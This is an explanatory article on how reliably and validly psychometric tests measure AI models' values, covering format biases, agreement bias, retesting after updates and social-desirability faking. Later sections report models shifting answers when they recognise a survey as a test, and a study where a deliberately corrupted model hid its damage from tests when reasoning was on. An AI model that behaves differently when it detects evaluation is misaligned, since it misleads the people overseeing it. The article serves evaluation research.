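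Other studies found much more stability in averages and rankings. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models answered a questionnaire ten times each after all 18 items had been paraphrased, and the new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.99. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models gave the same most common answer across three wordings in only 50 to 75 per cent of moral dilemmas, but the ranking of the dilemmas from least to most acceptable barely changed (correlations of 0.87 or more). Averages and rankings over many questions are steadier than single answers because errors partly cancel. A vendor's overall score may therefore be reliable even if the individual answers quoted in its report are not.

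Differences between test languages are harder to remove by averaging. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Repeat runs in the same language agreed well, but the profiles shifted between languages, with Chinese answers generally higher on loyalty and authority and lower on fairness. The models also left more questions unanswered in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 45 per cent of the English items, even after five attempts at each. A vendor that averaged only the valid answers would be scoring such a model on about half the test.

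Shao and colleagues also tried a second version of the instructions, but they did so two months after the first, so they couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the wording or from an update to the system. A vendor that wants to know why a score changed has to vary one thing at a time.

There has been less research on how the surrounding conversation affects scores. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured the values models expressed in simulated conversations on different topics and found that some model families were consistently steadier than others, but the models it tested are now old. Scores can also depend on the reasoning setting, which controls whether a model works through a problem before it answers. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), switching it on changed between 1 and 9 per cent of moral verdicts, depending on the model.

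### How the answer format can create a preference

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects what the question means, but both changed the models' answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Two studies of the same model could therefore have concluded that its values resembled those of different countries because they used different formats.

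Khan and colleagues then revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o, when made to choose between lives in two countries, valued human lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when they offered it four answers, none of them neutral. When they added a fifth, "No preference", it chose that in every comparison among 11 countries.

Forced choices may expose preferences that a model doesn't express when it can stay neutral, and the hierarchy did reappear without the neutral option. If so, the two formats measure different things, and a vendor should explain which one is relevant to the buyer. A model that ranks nationalities only when it has no alternative is a risk in a system that forces it to rank them, but perhaps not in other systems. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers set their methods in advance and have others try to break the results, but they do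 not call such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these format effects in more detail, using 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. Each question concerns a moral dilemma in which one course causes harm for the greater good. The model says whether it approves of that course and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. Let p₁ be the probability that it favours the course when "yes" means favouring it, and p₂ the probability when "no" does. Then

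stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.4, the model slightly favours the course (0.2), but its bias towards the word "yes" is twice as strong (0.4). An audit that asked only the first question would record firm approval.

Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", to separate the pull of a word from the pull of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a total pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same questions, at −0.08, so it would have passed a bias check that relied on flipping yes/no questions. With the neutral labels A and B, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it.

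The stances themselves were measurable once Huang stopped relying on one format. When models rated each course of action on numerical scales in 24 versions, a single random version preserved the order of the dilemmas well, with coefficients from 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect). Models' free-text decisions, which a second model classified, also agreed with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). These figures measure how consistently one model orders the dilemmas, and differences between models could be less consistent. The main analysis also covers only 18 dilemmas, and more trials on them don't show how models would judge others.

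Larger changes to the test can reorder a system's whole value profile. In *STONIC* (2026), conformity ranked ninth of ten values in one test interface and first in another, while universalism fell from second to sixth. The sample sizes also differed between the interfaces, so the interface may not explain all of the change.

### Steady answers to one kind of question

Recent models are often very consistent, which could make reliability seem like a problem of the past. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, or else a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked about each sure amount 50 times and found the point at which the model switched from one option to the other. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the standard deviation of that point was 0.002 tokens. For Claude Opus 5 it was 0.312, and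 showing all the choices together instead of separately moved the point by about 1.5 tokens. (The accompanying text calls Opus 5 the most stable model, but these figures are spreads, so larger ones mean less stability.)

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose the larger number. A calculation gives the same answer however someone phrases the question. If so, the models are stable in solving one type of problem, and may not be stable in other decisions. With tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk and almost perfectly steady. With dollars, it was still neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 per cent less than the average payoff to avoid the risk.

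A change like that may be sensible, since people are often more careful with large sums. Opus 5 was also more cautious when choosing for a person than for itself, which many buyers would want. So a vendor has to decide in advance which variations should not affect the score, such as the order of the options, and which may reasonably change it. It should count any change caused by the first kind as error and report separate results for the second. Otherwise, a buyer told only that a model is "risk neutral" might test it on small investments and then give it a pension fund, without knowing that it may choose differently with larger sums.

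### Dividing up the error

A vendor that has varied several things can use generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, to work out how much each contributes to the variance in scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory with the AI system as the thing measured. Each score is the sum of an overall average, the system's own effect, the effects of the question and the judge, the interactions among these, and leftover noise. A question that is equally hard for every system doesn't affect how they compare if all of them answer it, but an interaction, such as one system doing unusually badly on one question, does affect the comparison and counts as error.

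To estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, the vendor runs every model on every version of the test several times. Differences between identical runs show the random noise. If a model's average score varies across wordings by more than this noise can explain, and the other models' scores don't change in the same way, the excess is the interaction between model and wording. With only one run per version, the vendor can't separate the interaction from the noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per version.

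The result can change how a vendor spends its budget. Suppose true differences between models have a variance of 80, the interaction between model and wording has a variance of 30, and random noise has a variance of 20. If two models had the same true score, error alone would produce a gap larger than 1.96 × √(2 × error variance) only 5 per cent of the time.

| Design | Error variance | Reliability | Smallest clear gap |
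|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 50 | 0.62 | 20 points |
| One wording, 100 runs | 30.2 | 0.73 | 15 points |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 5 | 0.94 | 6 points |

Running ten wordings once each is much more useful than running one wording a hundred times, which only gives a very precise estimate of how the model answers that wording. The number of wordings a vendor tests may therefore matter more than the number of test runs it advertises.

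Some sources of error don't shrink with more questions or more runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes the randomness setting, the model and the scoring method among them. A vendor has to repeat the whole test under different settings or report how much the result depends on them. The judge can be the largest source. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how generously AI judges scored accounted for more than 94 per cent of benchmark variance under the default design. If the same judge scores every model, its generosity has little effect on the ranking, but it still affects whether a model reaches a pass mark like Prolific's.

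### Why an update calls for a retest

A score applies to the model version that was tested, and the buyer may be using a different one without knowing it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

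Changing the model version can affect results more than changing the prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares versions of Claude and other models as reviewers of scientific papers. Changing the instructions moved a given version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent. The set of papers was small and the task was different from a values test, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

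The AI judge needs the same attention, because upgrading it can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five version changes among models that grade essays. All five changed how severe the grading was, some making it harsher and others more lenient.

Kaplan's experiments show how a retest can miss a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, with a growing share of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to the test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The damage was concentrated in a few areas, such as compliance with harmful requests, so an overall score would also have missed it. Kaplan used two small models and caused the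 changes deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

A vendor can retest a model with a subset of its questions. Kaplan first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to see how large a difference noise alone produces. A vendor can do the same with its subset, then run those questions on the new version, with reasoning on and off, and compare the answers in each area separately. If any difference is larger than the noise, the old score no longer applies and the model needs the full test. The vendor should also keep the original answers, because the provider may withdraw the old version before the comparison is made.

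## Whether the score measures values or something else

Even a repeatable score depends on which values and situations the test's designers included and what they counted as a good answer, so evidence about what the score measures starts with those choices.

### Who chose the values

Shao and colleagues gave nine models a questionnaire on five moral foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Most models put fairness and avoiding harm above the rest, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity. A vendor can report these results without judging which are better, but to turn them into a single ethics score, the vendor has to decide whether respect for authority counts in a model's favour, against it or not at all. People disagree about that, so the vendor should publish its decision with the score.

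The list of values an assessment measures also depends on the theory behind it. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models using four theories. Schwartz's theory, which is popular among AI researchers, has ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and security. Hofstede's has dimensions such as long-term orientation and "masculinity", and it predicted the models' scores on a safety benchmark better than Schwartz's did. A buyer who sees only a values score of 87 can't tell which list the vendor used or why.

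The choice of test situations also affects what the score measures. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) warns that AI researchers often design a test for a complex attribute directly and leave out relevant parts of it. For example, direct questions are easy to write and grade, but an honesty test made up only of them would miss an agent that reports an unfinished task as done.

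Vendors usually check content by having experts rate how relevant each item is. This is necessary because if experts can't agree that an item concerns honesty, the vendor has no good reason to count it towards an honesty score. But the experts are judging the questions, and a model's answers may depend on things unrelated to what the questions are about.

Questionnaire items can pass a content review even when the scores barely distinguish one model from another. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed the content of five questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits. The original items, written for people, fell short, but items adapted for language models reached an acceptable standard. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models. Only 3 per cent of the variation in scores was between models, and four of the five traits were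 so closely correlated (0.92 or more) that they were practically indistinguishable. Training may be part of the reason, since models trained as assistants scored higher on socially desirable traits than other versions of the same models.

### What an honesty score should be related to

Cronbach and Meehl define an unobserved attribute such as honesty by a network of expected relations, some to other attributes and some to things people can observe. Researchers then check whether the scores fit the network. For an AI honesty test, the vendor might predict that:

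- models with higher scores more often report their own mistakes without being asked;
- they more often keep to a correct answer when a user objects;
- scores have little to do with politeness or the length of answers;
- if a developer trains a copy of a model to hide its mistakes, the copy scores lower.

If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong. A vendor that is free to revise the theory after seeing the results can explain away any failure, so it should write down its predictions first.

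Freiesleben argues that AI researchers should build the network before they build the test. The psychologist Denny Borsboom takes the stricter view that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess morality rather than to behave in certain ways. Messick and Kane judge validity by whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Their approach is close to the definition in the *Standards*, but Freiesleben thinks it offers limited help in working out what the attribute is.

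Borsboom objects that hardly any term in psychology can be defined precisely by its relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give the same model many more tests than any person would sit through, so the network of relations can be much richer for models than for people. This is a good reply for reasoning, his main example, because psychologists have a well-supported theory of how it relates to memory and other abilities. No theory of honesty in AI systems is as settled, so a vendor would partly be inventing the network it uses to check its own test.

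### Two attributes, two methods

In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to check part of the network. Researchers measure at least two attributes, each by at least two methods. They look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods measuring the same attribute, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement between measures of different attributes.

Suppose a vendor tests 100 models for honesty and fairness, measuring each trait with a questionnaire and a behavioural test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

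| | Honesty, questionnaire | Fairness, questionnaire | Honesty, behaviour | Fairness, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Fairness, questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Honesty, behaviour | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Fairness, behaviour | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.80) |

The honesty questionnaire shares 49 per cent of its variance with the fairness questionnaire (a correlation of 0.70) but only 4 per cent with the behavioural test of honesty (a correlation of 0.20). Unreliability doesn't explain the difference. Given their reliabilities, the two honesty measures could correlate at up to 0.85, and correcting for that raises their correlation only from 0.20 to 0.24.

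Honesty and fairness correlate strongly when measured by questionnaire, but only at 0.15 when measured by behavioural tests. If honest models were also fair, both correlations should be strong. The questionnaire score therefore mostly reflects how models answer questionnaires, unless the behavioural tests are bad. The matrix can't rule that out, so the vendor would need another method, such as having people read transcripts.

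Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. Earlier researchers had used human personality questionnaires, so poor agreement between the two could have arisen because the traits were designed to describe people. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing needlessly or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five internally consistent scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated these responses on the same five attributes, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them.

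On average, the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.09 with the models' own answers. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low figure, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For guardedness, or excessive caution, the human ratings correlated at 0.63 with the judges' ratings and at −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings, though that figure is very uncertain with 25 models. Within the questionnaire, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated ways (−0.07).

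Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, roughly how well they adapt to the user, correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If the difference is real, a vendor that validates a questionnaire against an AI judge is using two methods that share a bias, and will see agreement that human raters wouldn't confirm.

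### Capability, refusals and agreement

If a score doesn't measure values, it probably measures something else that differs between models. General capability is an obvious candidate, because Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between it and alignment scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied a standard statistical model to results from a public leaderboard, and the dominant factor it extracted seemed to be a proxy for the size of the language models. Kearns studied capabilities, but a factor that a vendor labels "integrity" could just as easily be a proxy for size.

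A vendor can estimate how much of the agreement between two tests is due to capability by calculating a partial correlation. For tests x and y and a capability measure c, it is

r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.60, which looks like decent convergent evidence, but each also correlates at 0.72 with capability. Controlling for capability leaves a partial correlation of (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.17. This adjustment can overcorrect, because a model has to be capable enough to notice a mistake before it can admit it. Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and each benchmark measures those capabilities imperfectly. This approach predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method that ignored measurement error. A vendor that can't do this should at least publish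 the correlation with and without the adjustment for capability.

Refusals can distort a score in either direction. A model that refuses every request will pass every item that asks for help with wrongdoing, so a behavioural test also needs harmless requests that a good model should accept. On questionnaires, models skip questions on some subjects much more often than others. In Shao and colleagues' study, 27 per cent of answers on loyalty were missing, compared with under 4 per cent on dominance and moral disengagement.

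Refusals are also harder to count than they seem. Contreras counted typical refusal phrases and found that models that used more of them tended to seem less guarded to human raters (r = −0.42), so the study did not use the count as evidence.

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree, or disagree, whatever the statement says. Test makers can detect it by wording half of the items in reverse, such as "I admit my mistakes" and "I hide my mistakes". On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, let F be a model's average answer to the forward items and R its average answer to the reversed ones. Then

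trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A model that averages 4 on both forward and reversed items has an honesty score of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of 1. If the vendor had used only forward items, the model's honesty score would have been 4.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied these formulas to answers from 56 models and almost 21,000 people on the same 300-item personality questionnaire. People who agreed more with forward items agreed less with reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait. For models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation, so bias accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to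 90 per cent of those between models.

The bias also makes a test look more coherent than it is. Across 29 personality and risk measures, Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 when nearly all the items pointed the same way. When the items were balanced, their average correlation fell to around zero. A vendor that reports a high alpha must therefore also report how many items it reversed. Behavioural tests need the same check, because if the risky option in a gamble is always B, a model that favours the letter B will look like a risk-taker.

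Meyer and colleagues' percentages describe differences between models' scores, not the makeup of any one model's score. If developers train their models towards similar characters, the models' traits will differ little. But the models' estimated traits also clustered around the midpoint, which one would not expect if they shared strong traits. Most of the 56 models were open ones with up to 70 billion parameters, and five gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48), though still more than the average person (0.09). So the problem is probably smaller, but still present, in the models that most companies buy.

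A score can also depend on how the model interprets the prompt. If a questionnaire includes "I like to go to parties", the model could answer as itself, as a typical person or as a character. Shao and colleagues told their models to answer as AI systems. Other researchers supply a biography, which changes what the score measures. Models may also answer differently if they recognise the questionnaire as a test.

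### One individual or a population of characters

Researchers disagree about whether human questionnaires work on models at all, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count respondents. To see what a questionnaire measures in people, psychologists give it to hundreds of them and use factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved dimensions that would explain which answers rise and fall together. In the simplest case,

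answer = loading × trait + error

where the loading is how strongly an item reflects the trait. Big Five questionnaires give five clusters of items in human samples, one for each trait.

Checking what a score measures requires answers that vary. Researchers can get this variation by testing many models once each or by having one model answer as many different characters. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) took the second approach. It combined 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models. Every respondent completed two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44.

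For the best models, GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. That was higher than the correlations between different traits by 0.48 and 0.51 respectively, and the researchers' standard for this difference was 0.40. The scores also correlated with 11 other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, agreeable characters reported less aggression. Models not trained to follow instructions failed almost completely, with Llama 2 70B having an average correlation of 0.00.

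These results are useful to a company that sells chatbots with distinct characters, because they show that a model can stay in character through 300 questions. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that the characters they assigned showed up in social media posts that the models wrote. But both questionnaires they compared were self-reports, which count as a single method in Campbell and Fiske's sense. All the variation also came from the assigned characters, so consistent answers across 1,250 characters show skill at role-play and are not evidence of a model's own values, such as honesty.

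For example, suppose models X and Y each play 1,250 characters, and two honesty questionnaires correlate at 0.90 across the characters within each model. With no character assigned, X scores 4.2 on the first questionnaire and 3.8 on the second, while Y scores 3.9 and 4.1. The first questionnaire ranks X higher and the second ranks Y higher, but a reader could not tell this from the 0.90 correlation alone.

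*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, by Hsu, Chou and Chen, gives a reason to expect good validity results from models playing characters. The study gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and asked the models to predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations between scales found in people, but exaggerated them. A model that has learned how human traits correlate can therefore produce convergent evidence for almost any established questionnaire, provided it has a character to play.

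Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, also used characters, but got much worse results. They gave 100 characters each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and examined whether the individual items formed the usual five clusters. The items did not cluster cleanly in any of the models. Splitting each trait into its three established sub-scales raised a standard index of fit from 0.79 to 0.90 for people, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.55 for GPT-4. Despite the poor fit, Cronbach's alpha for GPT-4 was 0.92.

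The human figure of 0.90 also missed the usual standard of 0.95, so psychologists have reason to question this questionnaire even when people take it. Sühr and colleagues accept that a longer questionnaire or a better model might do better, and the models they tested date from 2023. But the two studies don't contradict each other, because total scores can agree even when the individual items don't behave as they do in people.

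A more recent favourable study has less to do with values than its title suggests. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four models a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations. To get variation, they ran the survey 500 times per model, each time assigning a random answer to a random first question and letting the model see its earlier answers as it completed the rest. GPT-4o's alphas were 0.91 to 0.96, higher than those of 248 human customers. But every item is worded positively, so a model that keeps its answers consistent with the random first one will produce high correlations whatever the survey measures.

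Li and colleagues also report that the models' answers fit the same theory of shopping as people's. The relations had the same sign but differed in size. Ease of use mattered most to people's intention to buy (0.65, against 0.22 for usefulness), while usefulness mattered most in GPT-4o's answers (0.46, against 0.30 for ease of use).

Ye and colleagues' method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, uses a model's free-form answers instead of characters or questionnaires. It breaks the answers into short statements, and a second language model, trained for the purpose, scores whether each one supports or opposes a value. Across 17 models, pairs of values that should go together according to different theories correlated at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.21 for questionnaires. Questionnaires also produced positive correlations between values that should conflict, which agreement bias would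 cause. The new method largely avoided this.

Ye and colleagues suggest that their scoring model did well partly because it had learned which values go together. If so, some of the expected pattern comes from the scorer rather than the models it scores. On 791 blogs written by people, the method's scores for four broad values also correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those of an established tool that counts value-related words. Correlations this close to zero are very weak evidence that the two tools measure the same thing, although Ye and colleagues count them as support because they are positive. The older tool does miss values that a writer implies without naming, which may explain some of the disagreement.

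| Study | Respondents | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 characters in each of 18 models | Two personality questionnaires | Average r of 0.90 for the best models |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 characters in each of 3 models | Items within a questionnaire | No clean five-trait pattern |
| Li and colleagues | 500 conversations with each of 4 models | Items within a shopping survey | Alphas up to 0.96 |
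| Ye and colleagues | 17 models | Related values in free text | Average r of 0.57 |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | Forward and reversed items | 81 to 90% of differences due to bias |
| Contreras | 25 models | Self-report and human ratings of behaviour | Average r of 0.09 |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | Scores within and between models | 3% of variation between models |

Apart from those for Ye and colleagues' method, the favourable results come from variation within one model. A buyer choosing between models needs evidence of how they differ in the configuration the buyer will use. A vendor should therefore count each model as one respondent, even if it plays a thousand characters.

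Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding from this evidence that models have no stable dispositions. Human questionnaires may be the wrong instruments, and tests designed for models could do better. Serapio-García agrees with the critics that it matters what a test measures, arguing in *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that there is no point in setting rules without knowing what one is measuring.

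### Scores in other languages

To compare scores across groups, testers need measurement invariance, meaning that a given level of the trait leads to the same answers in each group. Comparing how traits relate to each other requires only equal loadings, which measure how strongly answers to each item change with the trait. Comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts, the answers expected at the trait's zero point. Suppose equally loyal models answer a loyalty item half a point higher in Chinese than in English. A vendor that tested one model in Chinese and another in English would then report a difference in loyalty that came from the translation.

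Shao and colleagues found that scores shifted slightly between English and Chinese for GPT-5.4 and more for Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemini models, so a vendor can't correct for language by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. The models remained recognisable across languages, so something about their answers carried over, but an English score is not a good basis for predicting how a model will score on a particular value in Chinese.

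Some of these differences may be real, and a buyer in Shanghai would want to know if a model defers more to authority when it works in Chinese. The vendor should report a separate score for each language it has tested and make no claim about languages it has not tested. Ye and colleagues tested their method only in English and say it needs multilingual work.

Translating a test also doesn't change whose ethics it represents. If experts in California decide what counts as a respectful refusal, a Chinese version of the test still scores models by Californian standards. The backgrounds of the people who check the scoring matter too. Contreras's raters all came from countries where English is the first language, and Ye and colleagues note that their annotators had similar backgrounds. A vendor selling in several countries should have people in each country judge the answers and publish where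 they disagreed.

### When a vendor can write "values"

In Schwartz's theory, values are broad goals and guiding principles that apply across situations and matter most when they conflict with something else. A vendor that says its assessment measures values is therefore claiming that the results would extend to situations it didn't test. That claim needs more evidence than a claim about the tested tasks alone.

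| What the vendor writes | What it should have shown |
|---|---|
| "Passed 184 of these 200 tasks" | The tasks, the scoring rule and the variation between runs |
| "Reports its own mistakes in customer-service tasks" | The same result on new tasks of that kind, in several wordings, with a scorer that agrees with people |
| "Is honest" | Agreement between different methods across models, weaker relations with other attributes, and checks for capability, refusals and agreement bias |
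| "Values honesty" | All of that, and the same priority in unfamiliar situations where honesty conflicts with another goal, such as finishing the task or pleasing the user |

On Cronbach and Meehl's approach, a model that reliably behaved in all these ways would count as valuing honesty for practical purposes, so the vendor would not need to find honesty inside it. Borsboom's view would also require evidence of an internal cause, but researchers who study models' internal workings can so far identify mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours.

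By this standard, AgentVibes has published support for a claim about answers to its own questions. Prolific can claim considerably more, because Petrova and Burden checked their scenarios with people and tested behaviour under pressure. The title of their paper refers to "character", but "behaviour on these 904 scenarios" would be accurate, because the 37 behaviours correlate so closely with each other and with capability that there is little discriminant evidence for the separate scores.

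The narrower claim may also be more useful. A company that wants a model to handle refunds learns more from a good test of whether the model reports its own mistakes in refund cases than from a general honesty score.

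## What happens when the system recognises the test

A model might admit its mistakes in a test of refund cases because it recognises the test. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, who always know they are being tested and can often see which answers the employer wants.

### Applicants who can see the right answer

Most people who read the item "I am always prepared" can guess which answer would help them get a job. Psychologists measure how far people can fake by comparing the answers they give when told to be honest with the answers they give when told to make the best possible impression. In a 1995 meta-analysis, Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin found that faking could raise scores by nearly half a standard deviation, which would move someone from the middle of the applicants to about the top third.

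Real applicants fake somewhat less than people who are told to fake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) found smaller differences between applicants and non-applicants than earlier research on instructed faking had found. Applicants may also differ from non-applicants for reasons besides faking. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, avoids this problem because the same people took each test both as applicants and when little depended on the result. They scored moderately higher as applicants.

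Researchers disagree about whether faking makes scores worse at predicting performance. Campion, one of the former editors on the panel that Morgeson and colleagues describe, reviewed 112 articles on faking and counted eight studies that found it affected validity and ten that found it didn't. *In support of personality assessment in organizational settings*, by Ones, Dilchert and colleagues, responded to the panel that many professionally developed measures are useful predictors of job performance. Several studies, including an earlier one by Ones and others, also found that faking had little or no effect. Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007) acknowledged in their reply, *Are We Getting Fooled Again?*, that they disagreed among themselves about how much faking matters.

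Exaggeration can also change who gets hired without changing the correlation much. Suppose 10 of 200 applicants exaggerate enough to take the top ten places. The correlation across all 200 may hardly move, but an employer that hires the top ten will hire only exaggerators. Some of the research that Morgeson and colleagues cite found this pattern, and the problem was worse when employers hired a smaller share of applicants. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of twenty AI models faces much the same problem.

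Faking can also make a test look more coherent. In a 1993 study by Schmit and Ryan, the Big Five traits were almost uncorrelated on average among students, but the factors that emerged among applicants correlated at 0.34 on average. The largest of these factors combined items from several scales that together described an ideal applicant. A very high Cronbach's alpha, like Prolific's, could therefore arise partly because models answer every item as an ideal assistant would.

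Some psychologists defend faking. Hollenbeck, another member of the panel, pointed out that Disney staff have to keep smiling while children stamp on their feet, so an applicant who can't fake a questionnaire may not manage the job either. In one study, supervisors gave higher ratings to people who had faked more, but another study linked faking on a conscientiousness scale to misconduct at work. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, argue that even if faking improves prediction, the employer no longer knows what the score measures. A conscientiousness score might mostly reflect an ability to spot what employers want.

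Employers have tried several ways to counter faking, including lie scales. A lie scale is a set of claims too good to be true, such as never having told a lie, and an applicant who makes many of them is probably faking. Of the 33 studies of detection in Campion's review, 12 reported some success, 7 reported none, and the rest only proposed methods. Correcting scores for suspected faking doesn't seem to improve their validity. Fewer studies looked at preventing faking, for example by warning applicants, and only three of ten reported clear success. Lie scales would be even harder to use on AI models, because some of the claims, such as never having stolen a pen, are true of a model.

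Forced-choice tests, which make the applicant choose between two statements that sound equally good, have a better record. Meta-analyses have found that they reduce faking compared with ordinary rating scales, especially when a lot depends on the result. Dipboye, also on the panel, thought the approach promising but doubted that employers could afford to develop such tests and keep them secret.

### Models also give the desirable answer

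Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions in each conversation. When the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Nobody had told GPT-4 to make a good impression, but its answers shifted more than twice as far as people's do when they are told to fake.

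GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90 per cent of the time. The shift in a model's answers when it sees 20 questions at once might also come from keeping those answers consistent. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 a single question and told it that the question came from a Big Five survey, its answers shifted about as much as when they asked five at once, so recognition probably explains much of the shift. Rewording the questions made little difference. Reversing all of them cut the shift by about half, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

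These models are now old, but newer ones can still shift their answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented characters, first answering honestly and then trying to make a good impression. The researchers measured the change in each trait as

effect size = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

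This figure is large when nearly all the characters move in the same direction, even if they don't move far, so it isn't comparable with GPT-4's 1.20. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 shifts (nine models on five traits) were significant and in the desirable direction. With pairs of statements matched for desirability, only 4 of the 45 were significant.

The matched pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the characters' intended traits, although most correlations were at least 0.50. Part of the loss may be because Okada and colleagues collected only 30 choices per character, compared with 60 ratings. The models were also explicitly told to fake, so the experiment shows what they can do, not how often they do it unprompted.

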